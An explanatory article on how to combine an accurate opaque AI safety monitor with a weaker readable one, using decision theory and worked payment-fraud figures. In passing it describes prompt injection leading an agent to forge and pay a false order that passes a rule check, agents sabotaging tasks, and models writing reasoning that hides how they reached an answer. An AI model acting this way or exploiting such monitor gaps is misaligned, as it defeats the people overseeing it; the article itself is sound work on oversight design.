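# When an accurate opaque safety monitor and a weaker transparent one disagree

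## The question, the two monitors and the possible rules

Companies that deploy AI systems often check what the systems produce before it takes effect. A monitor is anything that judges whether an AI output or action is unsafe. It can be a written rule, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. A company may run several monitors at once, and eventually two of them will disagree. The disagreement is hardest to settle when one monitor is accurate but gives no reasons that anyone can inspect, and the other makes more mistakes but shows its reasons.

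Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a dental practice. The practice has ordered gloves and masks from its regular supplier for $1,180, and the agent now requests a payment of that amount to the supplier. A classifier trained on past payments returns only a score, 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well above its threshold for raising a flag. A readable rule compares the payee and the amount with the order, finds that both match, and clears the payment.

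Either monitor could be right. An attacker may have planted an instruction in an email that led the agent to write a false order and then pay it. The payment would satisfy the rule because it matches the order to the cent, while the classifier might flag something odd in the sequence of steps. Or the classifier may be reacting only to the payment falling on a Sunday, which is harmless.

In the reverse case, the classifier returns 0.04 and the rule raises a flag because the invoice comes to $1,243, $63 more than the order. A clerk can open the two documents and look for a delivery charge that explains the difference. In the earlier version, the clerk had only a score, with no indication of what to check. Both versions are discordant cases, in which one monitor flags an output as unsafe and the other clears it. The question is what a company should do with such cases.

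Engineers have proposed rules of this kind for real agents. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) treats the underlying problem as checking whether a payment's purpose and details match what the user intended or permitted. A match with the order is only a proxy for that intent, which is why the false order gets through. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, runs eight checks in a fixed sequence, including a cap on each payment and a list of approved addresses. *Policy Cards* (2025) sets out rules for a bank's payments agent and ties each rule to recorded evidence, so an auditor can retrace the decision.

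### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most trained monitors give each output a score, which is higher the more the output resembles the unsafe examples in the training data. The monitor flags every output that scores above a threshold someone has chosen. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

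Calling a monitor accurate means little without stating its threshold, which can greatly change how many cases it catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, one detector for falsification caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a stricter threshold that flagged 1%. Yet the same detector looks excellent by AUROC, a common summary of a classifier's performance over all possible thresholds. It scored 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

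The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, and it is often high in test sets. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested monitors for conversations that could lead to significant harm, using test sets in which half the conversations were of this kind and half were harmless. The base rate is usually far lower in deployment, so a much larger share of the same monitor's flags are false.

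Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated monitor gives a score of 0.9 to a thousand payments, about 900 of them turn out to be unsafe. A monitor can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, because ranking only requires that unsafe cases score higher than safe ones. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to find the cases on which their classifier was least certain. Because its calibration was imperfect, a score of 0.5 did not reliably mean even odds, so they took the cases with scores nearest the median. Similarly, the 0.93 in the payment example can't be read as a 93% chance of fraud until someone has compared such scores with outcomes.

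The running example uses invented figures. An AI system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, a base rate of 0.1%. Monitor A is opaque, meaning that its verdicts come without grounds a person can check. It has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Monitor B is transparent, so a person can read its grounds for each verdict and check them against the case. It has a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

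B is worse than A on both counts. Any reason for giving weight to B's verdicts must be that people can read its grounds or that it catches some outputs that A misses. A is also better than many monitors researchers have measured. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best classifier that McKenzie and colleagues built caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they tried caught 55%.

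### Three things that people call transparent

A rule may be readable in full. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person, given the input and the parameters, can work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The payment rule passes this test easily. But Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

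Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for the requirement that each input, parameter and calculation make sense by itself. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's definitions, and decomposability is the one that payment rules can fail without anyone noticing. The evidence fields in *Policy Cards* include a risk score and a beneficiary screening score. If a trained model supplies the risk score, people can read a rule such as "escalate if the risk score exceeds 0.8" but can't check why the score came out at 0.85.

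A verdict may come with grounds that a person can check against the case, whatever process produced the verdict. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a person who asks an AI system whether a maze has a way out. If the system only answers "yes", the person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. When the system also draws the path, the person can quickly confirm it, even if the system errs more often than the person does. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide well only to the extent that they allow this kind of check. Most explanations instead describe the system's process, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced its answer. If the classifier in the payment example highlighted the supplier's name, the clerk would learn what influenced the score but still not know whether the payment was fraudulent.

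Fok and Weld note that a drawn path running through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a clearance from the payment rule shows only that the rule's checks found nothing. A flag points to something definite, such as the extra $63, which a clerk can confirm or explain away. B's grounds are therefore more useful to a person when B flags than when it clears.

A monitor may also give a written explanation that reads well but had little to do with causing its verdict. This matters because an obvious candidate for monitor B is a language model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving a verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must actually depend on them, they must leave out no critical cause,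 and the reasoning must be sound.

Models often fail to meet these conditions. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, and an analysis of its internal workings indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint. In other tests with hinted answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues relay a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

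*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference as two routes. Information can pass from the prompt to the answer through the written reasoning, or it can go directly to the answer and bypass the reasoning. Careful reading does not reliably reveal which route a model took. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models many times from successive points in a written solution and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two self-checking steps read almost alike, but one left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Capable language models that judged the text were somewhat better than a simple baseline at spotting the steps that mattered, but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed.

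Whether a language model's reasoning counts as transparent therefore depends on the case. If it contains the sentence "the account number on the invoice differs from the one on the order", the clerk can compare the two numbers, and it hardly matters whether the discrepancy influenced the model's verdict. The clerk has little to check when the reasoning is "the exchange has a manipulative tone". An unfaithful explanation does more harm when the model clears an output, because the clerk then has to trust that the explanation leaves out nothing important.

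### Why a linear probe is simple and still opaque

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal numerical state, or activations, of the model that a company wants to monitor. The linear kind is about as simple as a classifier can be. With *h* for the list of activations, it computes

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and *g* turns the sum into a probability. A patient person could do it by hand. What fails is decomposability, since the individual activations have no plain meaning to a reader and the weights inherit the problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried to translate the weights of one family of probes into vocabulary. The output was strings such as "agua", ".cool" and "elman", with no discernible theme in any model, dataset or layer.

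Researchers have to find out by experiment what a probe responds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a probe can score well by following something that merely tends to accompany its target. It can also pick up information that the model never uses. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two existing deception probes on false statements that deceived nobody, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor reciting a line. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these texts, but fewer than 36% of translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the texts and the other 4%. Gupta and colleagues limit the finding to these particular probes, but inspecting the weights of either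 one would not have revealed it.

A probe can be opaque in this way and still be a good detector. In their survey, Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter needs the relevant information to be present in the activations but does not need an explanation of the mechanism. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on agents that sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the bad steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The largest gap was 25 to 28 percentage points. The classifiers of McKenzie and colleagues were also probes, but the best language model outperformed them. A probe can therefore serve as monitor A, but being a probe does not guarantee that it is the more accurate monitor.

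### The candidate rules

A company that runs both monitors has to settle in advance what happens to a discordant case. These are the main options.

| Rule | A flags, B clears | A clears, B flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A always wins | Stop the output | Release it |
| Either can block | Stop the output | Stop the output |
| Both must flag | Release it | Release it |
| Combine the scores | Depends on the combined score | Depends on the combined score |
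| Arbitrate | A third judge decides | A third judge decides |

Combining the scores replaces two verdicts with one number and one threshold. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the probe's score with a language model's score on the cases where the probe was least certain. Arbitration sends cases where the monitors disagree to a third judge, usually a person, who may see B's reasons.

One system can combine several of these rules. In *AESP*, a payment that fails any of a policy's eight checks fails that policy, which is the either-can-block rule. If an agent has several policies, any one of them can release the payment, so it is stopped and sent to review only when all of them reject it. A company can also treat the two kinds of disagreement differently, for instance by letting A block on its own but sending B's flags to a clerk.

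### The clinical version and its limits

Hospitals face a similar problem when an opaque diagnostic system (in the place of A) contradicts a readable risk score or a doctor's own reasoning (in the place of B). Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, separates opacity about how a model works as a whole from opacity about how it reached one particular result. The clerk with the 0.93 and a doctor with an unexplained diagnosis both face the second kind, however well the developers understand the model in general.

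Grote also separates models that are roughly a doctor's equal, such as a second reader of mammograms, from models that far outperform the doctor, such as one that predicts kidney failure from patient records. The running example belongs in the second group. A doctor may have reason to object even to a model in that group. Grote cites systems that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote argues that a doctor cannot tell when to override a model without knowing whether its predictors fit medical knowledge.

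The analogy is weaker in other respects. A thief can read the payment rule and draft an order that satisfies it, which has no equivalent in diagnosing a tumour. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which borrowers can raise by requesting larger credit lines without becoming more able to repay. Doctors are also less transparent than a rule, since the reasons they give are after-the-fact explanations, and Lipton observes that people meet none of the strict tests of transparency.

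The largest difference is that a doctor who disagrees with the system can seek new information by questioning the patient again, ordering another scan or waiting a day, which may show which of them was right. The payment rule has only the payee, the amount and the order, and running it again on the same data returns the same verdict. A doctor is in effect both a transparent monitor and an arbitrator, so a trial in which doctors successfully overrule a machine is weak evidence for letting a fixed rule do the same.

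## What follows from accuracy and the cost of errors

Decision theory solves a simplified version of the problem. Several judges answer the same yes-or-no question, and the goal is to find the rule for combining their votes that will be right most often. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each judge is right with a known probability *p*, and the judges err independently.

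Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, arrived at the same rule separately. Each vote gets the weight

*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and the side with the larger total wins. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that a judge is right. These are 9 to 1 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 to 1 for one who is right 60% of the time. When independent judges agree, their odds multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. It takes six agreeing 60% judges to outweigh one 90% judge, since 1.5 to the sixth power is about 11.4 and to the fifth power only 7.6.

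When two judges' votes are weighted, the judge with the larger weight wins every disagreement, so the weaker judge's vote never changes the result. Giving the weaker judge a share in the decision lowers accuracy. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that two judges with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ who toss a coin whenever they disagree are right (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 of the time. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the pair is right only 75% of the time.

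Weaker judges become useful when the stronger ones cancel out. Shapley and Grofman consider five judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. One of the best judges deciding alone is right 90.0% of the time. A simple majority of all five does worse, at 87.7%, because the three weaker judges can outvote the two better ones. Weighted voting reaches 92.7%. (The paper prints weights of 0.954 and 0.176, which are base-10 logarithms although the text says base e. The choice of base never changes who wins.)

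With these weights, the two strong judges decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, which happens 18% of the time, the majority of the other three decides. That majority is right in 64.8% of these cases, compared with 50% for a coin flip, and the whole gain comes from this difference.

This theorem implies that a company with only two monitors, A and B, should follow A and ignore B. But B can change the decision once the model accounts for three facts: unsafe outputs are rare, a miss and a false alarm seldom do equal harm, and each monitor's error rate differs between unsafe and safe outputs.

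### Four combinations of verdicts

In the running example, 100 of 100,000 outputs are unsafe, and A flags 95 of them. Suppose again that the monitors err independently, so that B flags 60% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones whether or not A flagged them. Then B flags 57 of the 95 unsafe outputs that A caught and clears the other 38. It also flags 3 of the 5 that A missed. The same calculation for the 99,900 safe outputs, of which A flags 1%, gives the rest of the table.

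| Verdicts | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Share unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 57 | 50 | 107 | 53% |
| A flags, B clears | 38 | 949 | 987 | 3.9% |
| A clears, B flags | 3 | 4,945 | 4,948 | 0.06% |
| Both clear | 2 | 93,956 | 93,958 | 0.002% |

The monitors disagree on 5,935 outputs, about 6% of the total, mostly because of B flagging a safe output. Although A is more accurate than B, 96% of the outputs that only A flags are safe. Even among the outputs that both flag, nearly half are safe.

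When B flags an output and A clears it, the chance that the output is unsafe is 0.06%, lower than the 0.1% for an unchecked output. This is because A's clearance lowers the risk by more than B's flag raises it. Someone who sees only B's flag and the readable reasons for it could easily think the output is riskier than an unchecked one.

### The cost of a miss

None of these percentages is a decision. Let *p* now stand for the probability that an output is unsafe, *M* for the cost of releasing an unsafe output and *F* for the cost of stopping a safe one. On average, releasing the output costs *pM* and stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Stopping is cheaper when *pM* is the larger of the two. With *r* for the ratio *M*/*F*, that happens when

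*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*).

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, derive the same threshold for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, and credit it to work by Pauker and Kassirer in the 1970s. They measure each cost against the correct decision, so the cost of a miss here is the extra loss from releasing an unsafe output rather than stopping it.

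Suppose, for example, that all the outputs are payment requests. Paying a fraudulent request loses the whole amount, and wrongly stopping a genuine one costs $11.80 in delay. For the dental practice's $1,180 payment, *r* is 100, so the practice should stop the payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 0.99%. The threshold is 9.1% for a $118 payment (*r* = 10) and 0.05% for a $23,600 payment (*r* = 2,000).

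Comparing these thresholds with the shares in the table gives a different rule at each value of *r*. At *r* = 10, only the outputs that both monitors flag are risky enough to block. At *r* = 100, outputs that only A flags also pass the threshold, but those that only B flags do not, so the decision always follows A. At *r* = 2,000, outputs that only B flags pass it too, so a flag from either monitor is enough to block. The next table gives the total cost of each rule over the 100,000 outputs, in units of one false alarm.

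| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost at *r* = 10 | Cost at *r* = 100 | Cost at *r* = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both must flag | 43 | 50 | 480 | 4,350 | 86,050 |
| A always wins | 5 | 999 | 1,049 | 1,499 | 10,999 |
| Either can block | 2 | 5,944 | 5,964 | 6,144 | 9,944 |

At *r* = 10, adding B cuts the cost by more than half, a surprisingly large gain. With A alone, 8.7% of flagged outputs would be unsafe, just short of the 9.1% threshold, so the company would do best to release everything, at a cost of 1,000. A's flag almost outweighs the general presumption that outputs are safe, so B's verdict can decide the matter, as the three weaker judges did for Shapley and Grofman. When A has flagged an output, a flag from B raises the risk to 53% and a clearance lowers it to 3.9%.

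Many companies could not put a number on *r*. Nixon and colleagues suggest turning the formula round, so that the probability gives the ratio at which the decision changes:

*r** = (1 − *p*) / *p*.

One of their cases is a healthy 35-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms. Her chance of developing symptoms is about 6%, so antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. A doctor can often judge whether it is without putting a number on how bad either outcome would be. In the running example, the corresponding threshold is 25 for A's lone flags and about 1,650 for B's. A company that considers a miss a few hundred times as bad as a false alarm is between the two thresholds, so it can settle on "A always wins" without refining the estimate.

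The ratio of 1,650 also shows how extreme the either-can-block rule is here. The rule is worth using only when the threshold for blocking is below 0.06%, which is lower than the 0.1% base rate. Without monitors, a company with such a low threshold would have to stop every output, because even the average one would be too risky to release. Some systems do work under such conditions, but a company willing to run its agent unmonitored has no reason, with these figures, to let B block on its own.

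The base rate matters as much as how bad each kind of error is. If unsafe outputs were ten times as common, each of these ratios would fall to about a tenth of its value, and a flag from B alone would justify a block once *r* reached about 163. In a test set where half the cases are unsafe, like those of McKenzie and colleagues, the ratio for a flag from B alone would be only 1.65. A company with *r* = 2 that tuned its rule on such a set would let either monitor block an output, but at the base rate of the running example it should require both to flag.

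### Why A outranks B at every price

The likelihood ratio of a verdict is how many times more probable that verdict is when the output is unsafe than when it is safe. A flags 95% of unsafe outputs and 1% of safe ones, so its flag has a ratio of 95. It clears 5% of unsafe outputs and 99% of safe ones, so its clearance has a ratio of about 0.05. B's flag has a ratio of 12, and its clearance has a ratio of 0.42.

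*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, gives the formula for using such ratios, a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

In its example, an exercise test for heart disease is positive in 70% of patients who have the disease and 15% of those who do not, a ratio of about 4.7. A patient with a 30% chance of disease before the test has odds of 0.43 to 1. A positive test multiplies those odds by the ratio, which raises them to about 2 to 1, a chance of about 67%.

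The ratios of independent monitors multiply. If A flags and B clears, the combined ratio is 95 × 0.42, or 40. If A clears and B flags, it is 0.05 × 12, or 0.6. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 999 by these combined ratios gives the 3.9% and 0.06% in the table.

The logarithms of the ratios are the vote weights in a more general form of the judges' theorem, which gives each monitor one weight for a flag and another for a clearance. Dietrich proves in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that the best rule for independent judges adds up these weights and compares the sum with a threshold. The base rate and the costs affect only the threshold, so they determine how much evidence is enough to stop an output but not which of two outputs has more evidence against it.

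Dietrich also shows that a group can still rule out some decision rules when it cannot agree on costs or base rates. It need only accept that if it stops one output, it should also stop any output that is more likely to be unsafe. With the error rates of the running example, this principle excludes "B always wins". That rule would stop outputs with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and release outputs with a ratio of 40, which no cost ratio can justify.

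The underlying result, now known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma, is much older. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) asked which test catches the most true cases among all tests with the same false alarm rate. They found that the best test ranks the possible observations by likelihood ratio and flags everything above a cut-off.

A company that limits its false alarms has to compare how many unsafe and safe outputs it would stop by acting on each combination of verdicts. Stopping the outputs that both monitors flag catches 57% of the unsafe ones and blocks 0.05% of the safe ones. Adding the outputs that only A flags catches another 38% and blocks another 0.95%. Adding those that only B flags catches just 3% more and blocks another 4.95%. A company that stopped the B-only outputs before the A-only ones could therefore always catch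 more unsafe outputs with fewer false alarms by swapping them. The general proof uses the same kind of swap.

This approach suits a company that finds it easier to say how many false alarms it can handle than what a miss costs. If its clerks can deal with 1,000 wrongly stopped payments, it can follow A. That choice implies that a miss is as bad as between 25 and 1,650 false alarms, a range the company may want to check against its actual losses. Neyman and Pearson compare the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges should have to agree before a court convicts. The answer depends on whether the penalty is a fine or death, and on the danger of releasing the guilty. They write that mathematics can show how to control the two errors, but that the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

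*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar) applies the lemma to combinations of classifiers. There are 16 rules for combining two yes-or-no verdicts. If the monitors err independently and both do better than chance, only five can be best: release everything, block only when both flag, follow the stronger monitor, block when either flags, or block everything. In the running example, releasing everything is best when *r* is below about 0.9, and blocking everything is best when *r* is above about 47,000.

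If the limit on false alarms falls between the rates that two of these rules produce, the best policy is partly random. With a limit of 0.5% of safe outputs, the company would stop everything that both monitors flag and a random 47% of the outputs that only A flags, which would catch 75% of the unsafe outputs. If A also supplies a score, raising its threshold would probably work better than choosing at random under the same limit.

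The phrase "the stronger monitor" can mislead when a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate differ. A flag from A alone is stronger evidence that an output is unsafe than a flag from B alone, because the likelihood ratio of a flag divided by that of a clearance is higher for A. The result is about 1,880 for A (95 divided by roughly 0.05) and 28.5 for B. But a monitor that almost never raises a false alarm can score highly on this measure even if it misses most unsafe outputs.

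Suppose that a narrower readable rule replaces B. It flags only payments to an account that differs from the one on file. It catches only 20% of unsafe payments, but its false alarm rate is 0.005%, or one in 20,000 safe payments. The ratio for this rule is about 5,000. Among the 100,000 outputs, it would flag about six payments that A had cleared, one of them unsafe. The risk that such a payment is unsafe is therefore 17%, compared with 7% for a payment that A flags and the rule clears. At *r* = 100, the practice should let the rule block payments on its own. A very low false alarm rate matters more than broad coverage for a readable rule that has to overrule an accurate classifier.

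### What the model takes for granted

All of this depends on knowing the error rates. The rate that matters most for B's lone flags, the share of unsafe outputs that A misses, is hard to measure. To check the third row of the table directly, the company would have to label 4,948 outputs to find about three unsafe ones. A count of three is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the cost ratio at which B's lone flags justify a block could be anywhere from 560 to 8,000.

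Barreno and colleagues face a version of this problem because they estimate the likelihood ratios by counting how often each combination of verdicts occurs in training data, and some combinations are rare or never appear. In their experiments, handling the zeros as special cases worked better than the usual remedy of adding one to every count. Haker, Wells and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Classifiers Using Their Receiver Operating Characteristics and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, avoid joint counts by calculating the error rates of every combined rule from those of the separate medical tests. Their method doesn't require data from patients who took both tests, but it does assume independence.

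Dietrich calls that assumption "quite radical" because it requires that the evidence behind the different judgments not overlap. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a simple check in which the second test's error rates are calculated separately for patients who tested positive on the first test and for those who tested negative. If the rates differ, the tests are not independent. The primer adds that people seldom do this. In the running example, the company would have to find out whether B really catches 60% of the outputs that A misses. If both monitors miss the same well-made forgeries, B will catch fewer, and its lone flags will be weaker evidence than the table implies.

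The model also treats all unsafe outputs as one kind. Suppose that 95 of the 100 are familiar frauds, of which A catches 99%, and 5 are of a new type, of which A catches 19%. A's overall sensitivity is still 95%, and nothing in the table changes. Then thieves notice that the new type works, and the number of these frauds grows from 5 to 50. If B catches 60% of both types, the ratio at which a flag from B alone justifies a block falls from about 1,650 to about 200. A company with *r* = 1,000 should then switch from "A always wins" to "either can block", even though neither monitor has changed.

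Neyman and Pearson noticed that the best test against one alternative may not be the best against another. Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025) derive the optimal rule for such cases in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*. When the safe outputs follow one known pattern and the unsafe ones may follow several, the rule still compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold, but the ratio is weighted. Someone has to choose how much weight each kind of harm receives. Last year's frequencies are a poor basis for those weights when fraud adapts to the monitors.

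### Arbitration as a third option

So far the company has had to stop or release each output immediately. A doctor can also order another test, and *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* recommends doing so only if the result could change what the doctor does next. For example, a patient with typical angina has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises it to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would still treat the patient at 76%, so the test serves no purpose.

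*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaced the single treatment threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without further tests if it is above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between the two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both thresholds depend on the accuracy of the test, which is rarely perfect.

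The same method works for arbitration. Let *s* be the arbitrator's sensitivity, *f* the arbitrator's false alarm rate and *k* the price of one review as a fraction of the cost of a false alarm. A review costs *k*, plus *r* for each unsafe output that the arbitrator releases and 1 for each safe output that the arbitrator stops. Comparing this with releasing the output gives the lower threshold, and comparing it with stopping the output gives the upper one:

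lower threshold = (*k* + *f*) / (*sr* + *f*)

upper threshold = (1 − *f* − *k*) / (1 − *f* + (1 − *s*)*r*).

Suppose a clerk catches 90% of unsafe payments and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones, both worse rates than A's. Suppose also that the clerk's errors are independent of both monitors' errors, and that each review costs $2.36, a fifth of the cost of a false alarm.

At *r* = 100, review is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is between 0.28% and 6.8%. If the practice had only A, it would never use the clerk. Payments that A flags have an 8.7% chance of being fraudulent, which is above the upper threshold, so the clerk would miss too many frauds to make review worthwhile. For payments that A clears, the chance is far below the lower threshold. Adding B splits A's flags into two groups. Those that B also flags have a 53% chance of being fraudulent, and the practice should stop them at once.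 Those that B clears have a 3.9% chance, which is within the range, so the clerk should review them. At this cost ratio, B's verdict alone is never enough to overrule A.

At *r* = 1,000, the clerk should review B's lone flags instead of A's. Review is now worthwhile when the probability that a flag is correct is between 0.028% and 0.74%, and B's lone flags are at 0.06%. All of A's flags are too risky to entrust to this clerk, so the practice should stop them. Without arbitration, the practice would release B's lone flags, because A's verdict still prevails in every disagreement.

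| Cost ratio | Best rule without a clerk | Cost | Verdicts to send to the clerk | Cost with the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Both must flag | 480 | A flags, B clears | 383 |
| 100 | A always wins | 1,499 | A flags, B clears | 1,175 |
| 1,000 | A always wins | 5,999 | A clears, B flags | 4,536 |
| 2,000 | Either can block | 9,944 | A clears, B flags | 6,836 |

The cost falls by between a fifth and a third in every row, and in each case only one of the two kinds of disagreement goes to the clerk. Sending every disagreement to a person, as many arbitration schemes do, would be wasteful at low cost ratios and dangerous at high ones. At *r* = 1,000, a clerk who could overrule A on the 987 payments that only A flagged would release about 4 of the 38 frauds among them, at a cost of 3,800, whereas stopping all 987 would cost 949.

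At high cost ratios, the savings depend on the clerk reviewing 4,948 payments to stop fewer than three frauds, or about one for every 1,800 reviewed. The calculation assumes that the clerk still catches 90% of the frauds, and experiments would need to test whether people can sustain that rate when fraud is so rare.

The weights and tables so far would be the same if B were opaque but had the same error rates. Readable reasons matter once a person has to review the case, because a specific discrepancy to check, like the extra $63 on the invoice, can make the review faster or more accurate.

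At *r* = 100, having the clerk review B's lone flags is worthwhile only if each review costs less than about 5 cents, because the clerk's false alarms cancel almost all the benefit. If B's grounds let the clerk judge these cases without error, the practice could pay up to 72 cents per review. A quick comparison of two figures might cost that little, but a full investigation of the payment would not.

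The two thresholds are useful only to the extent that the company's probability estimates are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* examines Chow's rule, a standard pattern-recognition rule for when a classifier should decline to decide. The rule gives the best trade-off between errors and undecided cases only when the estimated probabilities are correct. Using a separate threshold for each class gave better results on remote-sensing images that combined data from several sensors. The company in the running example might likewise set separate review ranges for A's and B's flags, using the outcomes of past reviews of each.

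## Combining scores when errors overlap and calibration fails

The tables for the running example assume that A and B err independently. If they don't, the right decision can change even if each monitor's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same.

### When both monitors miss the same cases

A misses five of the 100 unsafe outputs, and B flags 60 of the 100. If their errors are independent, B will flag three of A's five misses on average. B may flag none of them if people wrote its rule and trained A's classifier from the same list of past frauds, or all five if the rule checks something A never sees, such as a register of verified bank accounts.

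Suppose a miss is 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Stopping an output then has a lower expected loss than allowing it once its risk exceeds 0.067%. The table shows what happens to the outputs that B flags and A clears, with losses again in units of one false alarm.

| A's five misses that B flags | Risk of B's lone flags | Cost if A always wins | Cost if either can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
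| None | 0% | 8,499 | 13,444 |
| Three (independence) | 0.061% | 8,499 | 8,944 |
| All five | 0.10% | 8,499 | 5,944 |

The company should release these outputs if the two monitors' errors are independent. But if B catches all five, the company should stop them, which cuts the total cost by 30%.

The unsafe share of the outputs that only A flags stays between 3.6% and 4.0% in all three versions, because moving two or three frauds makes little difference to a group that contains 38. But those two or three are most of the frauds that the group flagged only by B can contain. A company that has assumed independence therefore has little reason to worry about that assumption when only A flags an output, but good reason to worry when only B does.

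False alarms can overlap too. Both monitors might flag the first payment to a new supplier, which is unusual but normally harmless. Suppose B flags half of A's 999 false alarms instead of 5% of them, while its overall false alarm rate stays at 5%. Both monitors now flag about 500 safe outputs instead of 50, and the unsafe share of the outputs they both flag falls from 53% to 10%. When a miss was only ten times as bad as a false alarm, requiring both flags gave a total loss of 480, against 1,000 for releasing everything. The overlap raises the 480 to 930, so nearly all the benefit of the second monitor is gone.

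Since 100,000 outputs include only five frauds that A missed, the company could ask staff to invent frauds until a few hundred have got past A, and then count how many of those B flags. The result might not hold for kinds of fraud the staff didn't think of.

### Averaging two probabilities

A yes-or-no flag leaves out most of the information in a score. Suppose B is a readable points table, and the company has converted both monitors' scores into probabilities that match past outcomes. The company can then combine the two probabilities.

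The obvious method is to average the probabilities. Another is to average the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) and convert the result back to a probability. Suppose A gives a payment a 0.1% chance of fraud and B gives it 20%. The plain average is 10%. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 4, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of about 1 to 63, or 1.6%. At a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is 9.1%, so the plain average would stop the payment and the log-odds average would release it.

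If A's figure drops a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the plain average is still 10%, while the log-odds average falls to 0.16%. With rare events, a plain average barely changes when a monitor's estimate of the probability that an output is unsafe falls from low to extremely low.

Neither method is right in general. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too far from 0 and 1. They recommend adjusting the average with a curve fitted to past outcomes.

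*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) includes a puzzle that shows why forecasts are hard to combine when their evidence may overlap. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Each should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The combined forecast should stay at 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they watched separate flips, because each head doubles the odds. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

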